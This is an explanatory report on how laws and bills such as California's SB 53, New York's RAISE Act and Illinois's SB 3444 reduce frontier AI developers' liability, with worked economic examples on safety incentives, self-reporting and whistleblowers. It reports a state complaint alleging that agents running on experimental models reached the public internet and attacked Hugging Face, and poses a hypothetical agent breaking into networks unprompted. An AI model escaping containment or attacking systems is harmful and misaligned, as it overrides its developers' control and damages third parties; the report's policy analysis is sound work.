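# Safety protocols, whistleblower protections and good faith as grounds for reducing frontier AI developers' liability

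## Developer liability and the ways it can be reduced

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the largest and most capable AI models. When a model contributes to serious harm, its developer may have to compensate the victims, pay a penalty to a government, or both. Some laws, bills and academic proposals would reduce these payments, occasionally to zero, for developers that can show good conduct. This can include writing and following a safety protocol (a set of procedures for testing a model for severe risks and reducing them), submitting to outside checks, paying for safety research, keeping sound corporate controls, protecting employees who report dangers (whistleblowers), or acting in good faith.

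Lawmakers in other fields have long offered reduced liability in exchange for responsible conduct, but in frontier AI they have mostly imposed requirements instead. The statutes that California, New York and Illinois had enacted by December 2026 require the largest developers to write and follow safety protocols, and penalise those that do not.

### How a developer can be made to pay

Most of a developer's exposure comes from tort law, the rules that let people sue whoever harmed them. In the United States, judges made most of these rules, and each state has its own. The most common claim is negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a lack of reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that negligence already applies to AI companies without any new statute, because everyone owes reasonable care to the people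 their activities foreseeably endanger. Anyone who suffers physical injury or property damage can sue, but they must prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused their loss. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or a departure from the industry's usual precautions, as strong evidence of carelessness.

Negligence claims are harder to win when a criminal caused the harm with a model's help. Courts tend not to hold defendants responsible for a third party's misuse that they could not have foreseen. Frontier developers will struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since many of them have publicly acknowledged that criminals could misuse their models. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from suits over foreseeable misuse, and van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to split over AI in the same way. Victims may also lack proof, since a person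 whose bank password was stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Courts apply this rule to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area, which they rarely expand. They also tend not to apply it to a dangerous object once the maker has sold it. A model that escaped from its developer's own test environment would therefore fit the rule better than one that customers were already using.

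Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product sue its maker, under a mix of the two standards that varies from state to state. Most courts that have considered the question have declined to treat software as a product unless it comes inside a physical object. Florida is now testing that position in a suit it filed against OpenAI and its chief executive on June 1, 2026, seeking damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Two of the ten counts allege negligence and two allege product liability (The Next Web, *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*).

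A developer's safety work is central to a negligence case, where the main question is whether the developer took reasonable care. Under strict liability, a developer can be liable however careful it was, so its safety work doesn't protect it unless a statute makes that work a defence.

Developers may also have to pay punitive damages and civil penalties, which go beyond compensation. Punitive damages are an extra sum that a court can award to a victim when the defendant's conduct was reckless or worse. Evidence of a working safety protocol helps a developer contest them even if it loses on negligence, because a company can be careless without being reckless. Civil penalties are paid to the state for breaking a law, and normally only a public official can sue for them. ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026) reported that California's attorney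 general brought such a suit in November 2026. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that agents running on experimental OpenAI models got onto the public internet in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI, for about two and a half days. Its caption cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not its frontier AI statute, so a developer that has satisfied every AI-specific rule can still be sued under older, general laws.

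### Five ways the law can go easier on a developer

A liability mitigator is a fact about a developer's conduct that, by law, removes or reduces what the developer must pay for harm or for a violation. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post, is not a mitigator in this sense, because a platform doesn't have to be run well to get the protection. Van der Merwe and colleagues call a similarly broad liability shield for frontier AI ill-advised. They are more open to conditional shields, which a company earns by meeting set standards, though they worry that companies would then do no more than those standards require.

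Factors that reduce a developer's liability differ greatly in strength, as a hypothetical case shows. A developer releases a model after publishing a safety protocol and fully following it, including its tests for hacking ability. A criminal group then uses the model, which provides material help, to build malware that destroys $2 billion of property. The property owners sue the developer for negligence. In this hypothetical, they can prove causation, so the only dispute is whether the developer took reasonable care.

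The strongest possible rule is full immunity, a form of safe harbour in which a party that meets stated conditions cannot be held liable for a stated kind of claim. If the developer shows that it published and followed its safety protocol, the court dismisses the case. The owners recover nothing from the developer and can sue only the criminals, if they can be found. The court does not consider the protocol's quality unless the statute makes quality one of the conditions. SB 3444, a bill in Illinois, would create a liability shield based on the developer's own protocol.

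A rebuttable presumption is a weaker protection, under which the court assumes that the developer took reasonable care until the owners prove otherwise. Their lawyers would search the company's files for evidence such as a hacking test that staff knew was too easy or a warning that managers dismissed. The developer owes the full $2 billion if they find enough evidence, and nothing otherwise. Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so a presumption that ordinary evidence can rebut may change very little. If rebutting it takes clear and convincing evidence, or proof of gross negligence, the presumption comes close to immunity.

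A still weaker protection makes the protocol one factor among several in judging whether the developer took reasonable care. The jury hears that the developer followed its protocol, but also what rival companies were doing and what a stronger safeguard would have cost, and it can decide that a reasonable developer would have done more. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, listed factors of this kind. A court would probably reach much the same result without a statute because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, compliance with regulation is by default evidence of reasonable care, not a safe harbour. The protocol can also be used against the developer. If it lists cyberattacks among the risks to test for, the developer will find it very hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen one.

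A smaller penalty reduces what the developer owes the state but doesn't change the owners' claim. If a law set a maximum penalty of $1 million and halved it for companies with a working protocol, the developer would save at most $500,000, or 0.025% of the damage.

The weakest of the five is an exemption for honest mistakes. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Suppose the developer had announced before release that its model could give attackers no meaningful help, and had believed this on reasonable grounds, but it turned out to be false. The developer would escape a penalty for the statement but would still have to defend the $2 billion suit.

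### Why a duty is not a mitigator

A duty is something the law requires, with a penalty for failing to do it. A law can treat a safety protocol as either a duty or a mitigator. A developer that chooses not to write a protocol violates the law if the protocol is a duty, but only forgoes the liability protection if it is a mitigator. Complying with a duty doesn't necessarily reduce the developer's liability.

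SB 53, for example, imposes duties on developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these large developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety protocol. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, the measures the developer takes when a model crosses them, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased models. The law sets no minimum level of safety for any of the ten subjects and instead requires developers to meet the commitments in their own frameworks.

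A large developer that breaks those promises faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company subject to the penalty, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The statute has no rule for counting violations, so penalties for a long-running failure might total more than $1 million.

The developer in the hypothetical case kept its promises. If it also met SB 53's reporting rules and made no misleading statements, it owes California nothing under the statute, which penalises broken procedures rather than the harm itself. The $2 billion in harm might also fall outside the statute's definition of "catastrophic risk". That definition covers incidents with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carried it out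 with no meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a criminal group closely directed the model would probably not qualify.

None of this affects the owners' negligence suit. The California Legislature added a savings clause under which the act's duties add to those in other laws, relieve nobody of any other obligation, and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". A developer that follows its own framework therefore gets no stated protection from lawsuits. It can still show the jury that it complied, but because it chose the framework's terms, the argument is weaker than if it had met a regulator's standard. Had it ignored its framework, the owners could have used that as evidence of carelessness, and the lawsuit would then have threatened the company far more than the $1 million penalty.

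### The three enacted state laws

New York and Illinois have followed California closely. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), replaced most of the original text with provisions modelled on California's SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. In Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on July 6, 2026. It adds a yearly independent audit, the first such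 requirement in the country according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). As of December 2026, only California's law is in force.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million a year | Same | Same |
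| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties January 1, 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general; a state office can add $1,000 a day for disclosure lapses | Attorney general; a state agency can add $1,000 a day for disclosure lapses |
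| Protection from victims' lawsuits | None | None | None |
| Relief from state penalties | Good-faith statements; equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | Same as California | Good-faith statements; equivalent federal rules for the whole act |

All three statutes contain the savings clause in nearly identical words. New York and Illinois also state that a violation gives private citizens no right to sue under the act. California has no such express bar, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, though there too only the attorney general can seek the penalties. The bars prevent a victim from suing merely because a developer lacks a framework, but they leave an ordinary negligence claim intact.

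The federal rules in the last row let a developer comply with state law by following a federal standard instead. A state agency must first designate the standard as equivalent, and the developer must declare that it will follow it. The state then treats the developer as compliant to the extent that it does so. In California and New York, this covers only the reporting of safety incidents. Illinois extends it to the entire act if the federal standard also requires independent audits. Wilson Sonsini calls these provisions safe harbours, but they protect a developer only from the state's own penalties, and failing to meet the chosen federal standard is itself a violation.

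A defendant might also cite New York's clause that nothing in the act prevents a large developer from arguing that some other person or factor was responsible for a catastrophe. In the invented case, the developer would certainly blame the criminal group. But the clause only preserves an argument that any defendant could already make, including a developer with no protocol.

Federal legislation could change all of these rules. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for federal AI legislation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reported that the framework asks Congress to override state laws on AI developers' liability. Savings clauses in state laws would not prevent this, because a state legislature cannot preserve a remedy that Congress has validly displaced.

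## How reduced liability changes the incentive to take care

Economists expect a company that must pay for the harm it causes to keep spending on safety as long as each extra dollar saves it more than a dollar in expected damages. A liability mitigator changes this calculation. It can make the company more or less careful, depending on what the company must do to qualify and how likely it is to be caught if it only pretends to comply.

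### A worked example

Suppose that a developer is about to release a model that could cause a $2 billion disaster, as in the hypothetical malware attack. The figures below are invented. Without special care, the chance of disaster is 2%. Thorough testing and safeguards cost $10 million and cut it to 1%. A written protocol costs $1 million to produce and doesn't reduce the risk by itself. The developer can pay any damages in full and chooses whatever costs it least on average. Taking care is worthwhile for society because it costs $10 million and lowers the expected harm from $40 million to $20 million.

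Under strict liability, a careless developer expects to pay 2% of 2,000, or 40, in damages. A careful one spends 10 and expects to pay 20 in damages, for a total of 30, so the developer takes care.

Now suppose a legislature grants immunity to any developer that publishes a protocol. Publishing costs 1 and removes the damages. The developer then pays 1 in total without taking care and 11 with it, so it stops taking care. The victims' expected losses double, and they recover nothing.

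If the immunity instead requires a reliable inspector to verify that the developer took care, a careful developer still pays 11. A careless one remains liable and expects to pay 40, so the developer chooses to take care.

In practice, inspectors miss things, so a developer might publish the protocol, skip the care and claim the immunity anyway. Let q be the probability that someone exposes this, in which case the developer loses its immunity and owes damages as usual. Faking care then costs the developer 1 + 40q on average, while real care costs 11, so real care is cheaper only if q is above 0.25.

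But frontier developers mostly face negligence claims, not strict liability. If courts always judged care correctly, a careful developer would pay 10 and a careless one 40, so developers would take care even without a mitigator. If courts sometimes missed carelessness but never held a careful developer liable, taking care would still cost less as long as they caught carelessness in more than a quarter of cases, the same threshold as for faking. A conditional shield therefore improves on ordinary negligence law only if its checks expose carelessness more often than a lawsuit would, and a shield granted for publishing alone reduces the chance of exposure to zero.

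The best argument for a liability shield is that juries also mistakenly hold careful developers liable. If juries decided by tossing a coin, a careful developer and a careless one would each expect to pay 20, so taking care would save a developer nothing. With reliable verification, the careful developer would again expect to pay less than the careless one.

### Companies that cannot pay for the harm

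A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it would owe. Suppose the developer is worth only 800. Bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, so under strict liability its expected cost is 2% of 800, or 16, without care and 10 plus 1% of 800, or 18, with care. It therefore skips the care, although the danger to others is unchanged. With these numbers, strict liability gives no financial reason to take care to any developer worth less than 1,000, which is half of the harm.

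Immunity for verified care still gives this developer a reason to take care, because care with immunity costs it 11, while going without both costs it 16. But it has less to lose from faking care, which costs it 1 + 16q, where q is the chance that the fake is detected. Real care is therefore cheaper only if q is above 0.625. A developer worth less than 550 would go without both care and immunity even if verification were perfect, because doing so would cost it less than 11.

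| Rule | Can pay in full: no care | Can pay in full: care | Worth 800: no care | Worth 800: care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 40 | 30 | 16 | 18 |
| Negligence, if courts never err | 40 | 10 | 16 | 10 |
| Immunity for publishing a protocol | 1 | 11 | 1 | 11 |
| Immunity for care, perfect verification | 40 | 11 | 16 | 11 |
| Immunity for care, chance q of exposing a fake | 1 + 40q | 11 | 1 + 16q | 11 |

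*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) puts the problem in general form. Let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. Society is best off with the x that minimises x + p(x)h. A company with assets A, whose victims sue with probability r, instead minimises x + p(x) · r · min(h, A). If r is below 1 or A is below h, it takes too little care. If victims of the richer developer sued only half of the time, taking care would cost it 20 under strict liability, the same as not taking care. Shavell had in mind health and environmental harms, which are hard to trace or spread over many people, and harms from the misuse of AI can be both.

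The table also shows that negligence works better than strict liability when a company cannot pay for the damage it causes. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor and one of van der Merwe's co-authors, makes this argument about frontier developers in the 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. The more profitable way carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion in damage, and the other carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it picks the more profitable release. Under negligence, the safer release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care.

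Another of his examples reveals a limit to the argument. A developer worth $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes:

- a basic one for $10 million, which cuts the risk from 2% to 1%
- an advanced one for $50 million, which cuts it to 0.5%
- a comprehensive one for $200 million, which cuts it to 0.1%

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt either the advanced or the comprehensive regime. On expected damages alone, the numbers support this only for the advanced regime. A developer that stops at the basic regime, and is certain to lose in court after a disaster, expects to pay $60 million, which is the regime's $10 million cost plus a 1% chance of losing its $5 billion in assets. It would spend $50 million on the advanced regime to secure a finding of reasonable care, but not $200 million on the comprehensive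 one, even though the comprehensive regime would reduce society's expected loss by $1.8 billion compared with the basic one. Managers who fear for their reputations may spend more. Still, a mitigator is worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes, which cannot exceed the developer's assets.

Liability can even make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer that expects a ruinous judgment for harm it has already caused may gamble on a risky new model that could earn enough to save it. If the gamble fails, the developer loses little more than it would have lost anyway. Ramakrishnan thinks that negligence liability weakens this effect, since further recklessness could turn the jury against the developer, but that any exposure to liability will produce some of it.

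### Liability alongside regulation

A government can also require care directly, through regulation. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether companies could pay in full, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Frontier AI developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability, but the harm could be very large and difficult to trace to a model, which favours regulation.

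In Shavell's formal model, the regulator cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it sets one standard for all of them based on the average risk. Low-risk companies then spend too much on care and high-risk companies spend too little. Adding liability partly corrects this, because the more dangerous companies exceed the standard to avoid damages. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability. Combining the two is generally best, but liability alone is better if companies always face the full cost of the harm and can pay it. Regulation alone does just as well as the combination if liability is too weak to make any company exceed the standard.

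Full immunity for meeting a standard removes liability from Shavell's combination of standards and liability. Suppose a second developer meets the same standard, but its model could cause 10,000 of harm, and spending another 15 would cut that risk from 1% to 0.5%. The extra spending would prevent 50 of expected harm. A solvent developer that remained strictly liable would spend the 15, but an immune one would not. Van der Merwe and colleagues raised this worry about conditional shields. SB 53 keeps both standards and liability, though each developer writes its own standard.

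Shavell's results also imply that immunity reduces safety least where liability was already too weak to affect how much care developers take. Victims would still lose whatever compensation a bankrupt company could have paid them.

### When looking for wrongdoing increases the penalty

Besides reducing risk, as in the example so far, much safety work produces evidence. A developer that monitors how people use its model, or investigates a strange test result, creates records that prosecutors and victims can later obtain.

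In *Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (1997), Arlen and Kraakman analysed this problem for companies whose employees commit crimes such as fraud or price fixing. They distinguish preventive measures, such as stricter controls over cash, from policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make wrongdoing more likely to be discovered. Strict liability encourages prevention well, because the company knows its own business and gains whenever it avoids a wrong, but it can discourage policing altogether.

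In one example, five employees will break the law if nobody monitors them, and the authorities will detect each offence with probability 1/5. Monitoring reduces the number of offenders to three but raises the probability of detection to 1/2. If the company pays a fine F for each detected offence, it expects to pay F without monitoring and 1.5F with it, plus the cost of monitoring. A larger fine widens this gap and makes monitoring even less attractive.

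Arlen and Kraakman propose a high default penalty, with a lower one for companies that monitor and investigate properly and report what they find. In their basic version, each penalty equals the harm from one offence divided by the chance of detecting it. Suppose that each offence does harm of 10, and that monitoring cuts a company's offences from five to three and raises the chance of detecting each one from 1/5 to 1/2. The default penalty for a detected offence is then 50 (10 divided by 1/5), and the reduced penalty is 20 (10 divided by 1/2). The company expects to pay 50 in total if it doesn't monitor, and 30 plus the cost of monitoring if it does. It will therefore monitor whenever monitoring costs less than 20, which is the harm from the two offences prevented.

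The lower penalty also makes the company's threats believable. Employees may know their employer records calls but doubt that anyone listens to them. Under strict liability they are often right, since the company gains from announcing a review but not from carrying one out. If the company must review the calls to get the smaller penalty, it has a reason to do so.

They keep the reduced penalty well above zero for two reasons. First, courts cannot list every preventive measure a company ought to take, such as ending a bonus scheme that rewards rule-breaking, but a company that still pays something for each offence will look for those measures itself. Second, it will consider whether the activity is worth the risk. In the worked example, suppose the release would earn the developer 15 before safety costs. With immunity for verified care, it spends 11 on care and gains 4, while other people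 bear 20 of expected harm. Under strict liability, the release would cost it 30, so it would hold the model back.

Ramakrishnan disagrees on this last point. A powerful model may greatly benefit people who pay the developer nothing, and strict liability takes no account of those benefits. A model that can find software flaws, for instance, helps defenders as well as attackers. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law can cover the decision to release a model. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

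### Rewards for self-reporting

Self-reporting means telling the authorities about one's own violation before they find it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed how to reward it without weakening deterrence. Suppose the fine for a violation is 100 and the authorities detect one violation in ten. A violator who stays silent faces an expected fine of 10. If the law charges those who come forward 10, or slightly less, they will report. Breaking the law costs as much as before, so no more people break it, and the authorities save money because they need to inspect only those who have not reported. Violators who dislike risk also benefit from reporting, because they pay a fixed sum instead of risking the full fine.

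The scheme fails without inspections. If violators had no chance of being caught, none would report themselves and pay a penalty. Kaplow and Shavell prove that in their model the best inspection rate is always above zero with self-reporting, whereas without it the best rate can be zero if inspections are expensive enough.

This result is more complicated for companies. The people in Kaplow and Shavell's model already know what they have done, but a company often has to search for its violations first, so the reward for reporting must also make the search worthwhile. Arlen and Kraakman add that once a company has found a violation, it will weigh the penalty it would face if it reported against the chance that the government would have discovered that particular violation.

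For an AI developer, the larger obstacle is that victims can sue too. Suppose a developer discovers that its model contributed to the 2,000 disaster, that silence would keep this secret with probability 90%, and that it would lose any lawsuit. Staying silent costs it 200 in expected damages, while reporting costs it 2,000. Waiving a state penalty of 1, California's maximum for a single violation, would make no practical difference. To encourage reporting, the law would have to either reduce the victims' damages or require the report and penalise silence heavily.

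### Effort that nobody measures

A mitigator rewards whatever an inspector or court can observe. Arlen and Kraakman note that courts can check durable precautions, such as recording equipment, far more easily than human effort. Similarly, a court could confirm that a developer ran a list of tests but would struggle to judge how hard its staff tried to make the model misbehave.

Suppose the 10 spent on care in the worked example has two parts. Logged tests cost 6 and cut the risk from 2% to 1.7%. Following up odd results, which leaves little record, costs 4 and cuts the risk further, to 1%. If the law grants immunity for the logged tests, the developer spends 7 on the tests and the protocol and drops the follow-up, from which it gains nothing. The expected harm is then 34, compared with 20 under full care.

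A partial reduction works better here. If the logged tests and protocol only halve the developer's damages under strict liability, the follow-up still saves it 0.7% of 1,000, or 7, and costs 4, so the developer does both the logged work and the follow-up.

But halving the damages from 2,000 to 1,000 does nothing for the developer worth 800, which would go bankrupt either way. Lawmakers therefore face a trade-off. A partial reduction preserves solvent companies' incentive to take precautions that nobody measures, but only a much deeper reduction, close to immunity, gives a judgment-proof company a reason to take part.

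Legal scholars had a related argument over state rules that barred the use of a company's internal environmental audits against it in court. David Dana objected that companies would move money from preventing pollution to auditing it. Arlen and Kraakman, who criticised these rules on other grounds, agreed that auditing would grow relative to prevention but saw this as an advantage, because companies audited too little. Their reply depends on the company still paying in full, on average, for the pollution it causes. A safe harbour that removes liability for the harm itself would take away that reason to keep investing in prevention.

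### Whether liability discourages investigation

Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to safety research at frontier developers. A developer that studies a danger may create evidence that its model caused a particular harm and evidence that it knew of the risk, and the latter can expose it to punitive damages. Litigation over toxic substances has long given manufacturers the same reason not to test their products. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse in AI because a few companies hold much of the relevant expertise and some of the gravest risks are still poorly understood.

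Ramakrishnan acknowledges that a developer can argue the same records prove its diligence. Negligence law can also penalise a developer for failing to look for risks, so ignorance is not a reliable defence. Van der Merwe and colleagues find it plausible that a company would be liable under existing law if it released a model without carefully evaluating how people might misuse it, and a criminal then used the model to build a computer worm.

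Skipping safety tests may still be in a developer's interest. A victim who sues over missing tests must usually show that the tests would have prevented the injury, for example because the developer would have delayed the release or added safeguards. Ramakrishnan points out that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless, but a developer cannot be sure how a court will rule. A damaging internal memo, by contrast, is certain to help the plaintiff. The incentive to investigate is probably strongest for tests that every rival runs, because skipping them would look careless, and weakest for research into dangers that nobody else has studied.

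Changing to strict liability would not solve the problem. Juries could still award punitive damages for known risks, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become more damaging because the victim would no longer have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer choosing between offering a model through its own servers, which can log misuse, and publishing the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. Publishing the weights makes an attack harder to trace, which is a reason to publish under strict liability. A developer subject to a negligence rule must also consider that a court may find the riskier release careless.

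Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they caused harm and had either failed to investigate and disclose it or not hired competent independent evaluators. This resembles Arlen and Kraakman's high default penalty, except that the lower rate is ordinary compensation. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would fully offset the incentive to stay ignorant, and concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and give independent parties the power to check.

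SB 53 goes only part of the way, since a developer worried about lawsuits can promise fewer tests in its framework.

### Who would expose a fake

With immunity for verified care, q must be above 0.25 for a developer that can pay in full and above 0.625 for the one worth 800. Penalising faking before any disaster happens would lower these thresholds, and Arlen and Kraakman recommend considering this for companies whose assets a large judgment would exhaust. If the smaller developer also paid a fine of 10 whenever someone exposed its fake, whether or not a disaster followed, its threshold would fall to just under 0.4. A fine of 1 would lower it only to 0.59.

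The other way is to raise q itself. Outside inspectors can do this, but Arlen and Kraakman warn that companies withhold information from outsiders and can quietly negotiate with the monitors they pay. Employees often know more. Suppose ten people know that a developer skipped its safety work, and each decides independently whether to tell the authorities. Then q reaches 0.25 if each has about a 3% chance of speaking up, and 0.625 if each has about a 9% chance. In practice their decisions are linked, because a company that punishes the first person to report may silence the other nine.

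A developer relying on a fake safety protocol has a strong incentive to discourage whistleblower reports. Even an honest developer may hesitate to set up a reporting channel because, like the monitoring in Arlen and Kraakman's example, it can reveal violations for which the company will then have to pay.

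## Liability shields based on a developer's own safety protocol

The cheapest way for a state to reward safety work is to base liability protection on the protocol a developer writes for itself, because the state then needs no inspectors or technical standards. A court examines the protocol only after a disaster. How much protection the developer gets, and what it must do to earn it, depends largely on whether the court can judge the protocol's quality or only check that the developer published and followed it.

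### Protocol quality as evidence of care

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the bill known as SB 1047 that Governor Newsom vetoed, left quality to the court. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken that care, all of them "relevant but not conclusive":

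- the quality of the developer's safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer implemented and followed it
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
- the quality and rigour with which the developer investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks of critical harm

A developer could not win just by matching its rivals. If every company's protocol were poor, a poor one would count as comparable, but the court could still find against the developer on quality and rigour.

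These considerations applied to suits by the attorney general, who would have enforced the bill. A savings clause left victims' own negligence claims to ordinary law, where a protocol already counts as evidence. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation that caused harm, and 30% for later violations. A developer that had spent $1 billion on that computing power could have owed $100 million for a first violation, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53, which California adopted later.

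### SB 3444 clause by clause

Illinois legislators considered a far stronger protection in SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on February 4, 2026, and it was still in committee in late March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026). It would apply to any company that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing, regardless of the company's revenue.

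The shield covers only "critical harm", which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm must also come from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model that had no meaningful human intervention and would be a crime if a person did it. The malware attack in the earlier example would probably fall outside the shield because a criminal group directed it.

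When immunity applies only above a minimum level of harm, a developer can owe less for causing more damage. A careless developer whose model causes $990 million of damage owes the victims all of it, but one whose model causes $1.01 billion can owe nothing. In a case near the threshold, the victims would try to show that their losses were smaller, and the developer would try to show that they were larger.

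Under Section 10, the shield applies only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly (recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk), though the bill doesn't specify who has to prove this. The developer must also have published a safety protocol, adhered to it "prior to the release of the frontier model", and published a transparency report at the time of release.

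The requirement to follow the protocol therefore ends at release. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a deployed model, but a developer that stopped monitoring the day after release would keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless. The wording is also hard to apply when an unreleased model causes harm, because a court would have no release date by which to judge the developer's compliance. According to California's complaint against OpenAI, for example, unreleased experimental models attacked Hugging Face.

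Section 15 requires only a "high-level summary" of seven subjects: testing procedures, risk thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties, cybersecurity, monitoring after deployment, and the process for deciding when a model needs further assessment. For the thresholds, the developer must include an "illustrative summary of the potential actions the developer may take", which is hard to breach because it describes only what the developer may do. Under section 20, the transparency report must identify the model and summarise the test results and the steps taken to address any risks, but the section sets no standard that the results must meet. Developers can redact both documents to protect the model's security, trade secrets and proprietary information.

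SB 1047 would have demanded much more of a protocol, as this comparison shows.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal role of the protocol | A duty, and evidence of reasonable care | A condition of immunity |
| Detail | Enough for a third party to check compliance readily | High-level summary |
| Minimum standard | Measures that would amount to reasonable care if successfully implemented | None |
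| When the developer must follow it | Throughout the model's life cycle | Before release |
| Outside checks | Yearly independent audit | The developer describes "whether and how" it uses third parties |
| Access to the unredacted text | Attorney general, on request | No provision |
| Changes | Dated records; publication within 30 days of a material change | No provision |

A developer can skip both documents for a new model if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or critical risks from a model it has already evaluated in a similar way. This saves developers from repeating the paperwork for every minor update. But the exemption depends on what the developer expected, and a developer that runs fewer tests will foresee fewer differences, although victims could argue that its expectations were unreasonable. The developer must also compare the new model with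 one it has evaluated, which makes it harder to reach a much more dangerous model through a series of small, unexamined updates.

A developer with a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which covers codes of practice. It could instead enter an agreement that gives a federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation and allows the government to release information about evaluations of publicly released models. The developer would have to certify this agreement to the attorney general. A false certification would violate the act, but the bill sets no penalty.

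Neither route depends on results. The developer must agree to the European requirements but doesn't have to meet them to keep the shield. A federal agency's finding that a model was dangerous would not in itself remove the shield, though it would help victims argue that the developer was reckless. Even that argument might fail, because a developer that follows either route is treated as complying with all of subsection (a), including its condition on intent and recklessness. Read literally, the bill would protect a reckless developer. A court would probably resist this reading, since nothing else in the bill suggests that its drafters intended it.

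Section 25 also treats a developer as compliant in Illinois if it complies with another state's "substantially similar" safety framework. A company could therefore claim immunity in Illinois for work that California's SB 53 already required, such as publishing a safety framework. The same section ends the act, including its liability shield, if the federal government adopts overlapping requirements.

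The bill does not require the protocol to be adequate. A developer could qualify without protecting whistleblowers, hiring an outside assessor, reporting incidents or spending any particular amount on safety.

### Three test cases

Both state bills would cover a disaster in which a customer gives an AI agent a routine task and the agent, with nobody directing it, breaks into several companies' networks and destroys $2 billion of property.

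A developer could have a weak protocol and follow it perfectly. The protocol might require only one hacking test, built from old and simple attacks, while rival developers have experts probe their models for weeks. Under SB 3444, the developer would owe nothing unless it was reckless, and victims would find few internal warnings because it ran only one easy test. A rival that tested more thoroughly, found troubling signs and released its model anyway would be easier to call reckless. In the earlier worked example, the developer with the weak protocol would spend 1 on the protocol, plus a little on the test, and avoid up to 40 in expected damages.

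The same developer would probably lose under SB 1047. Following its protocol faithfully would count in its favour, but the protocol's poor quality, the comparison with rivals and the thin investigation would count against it.

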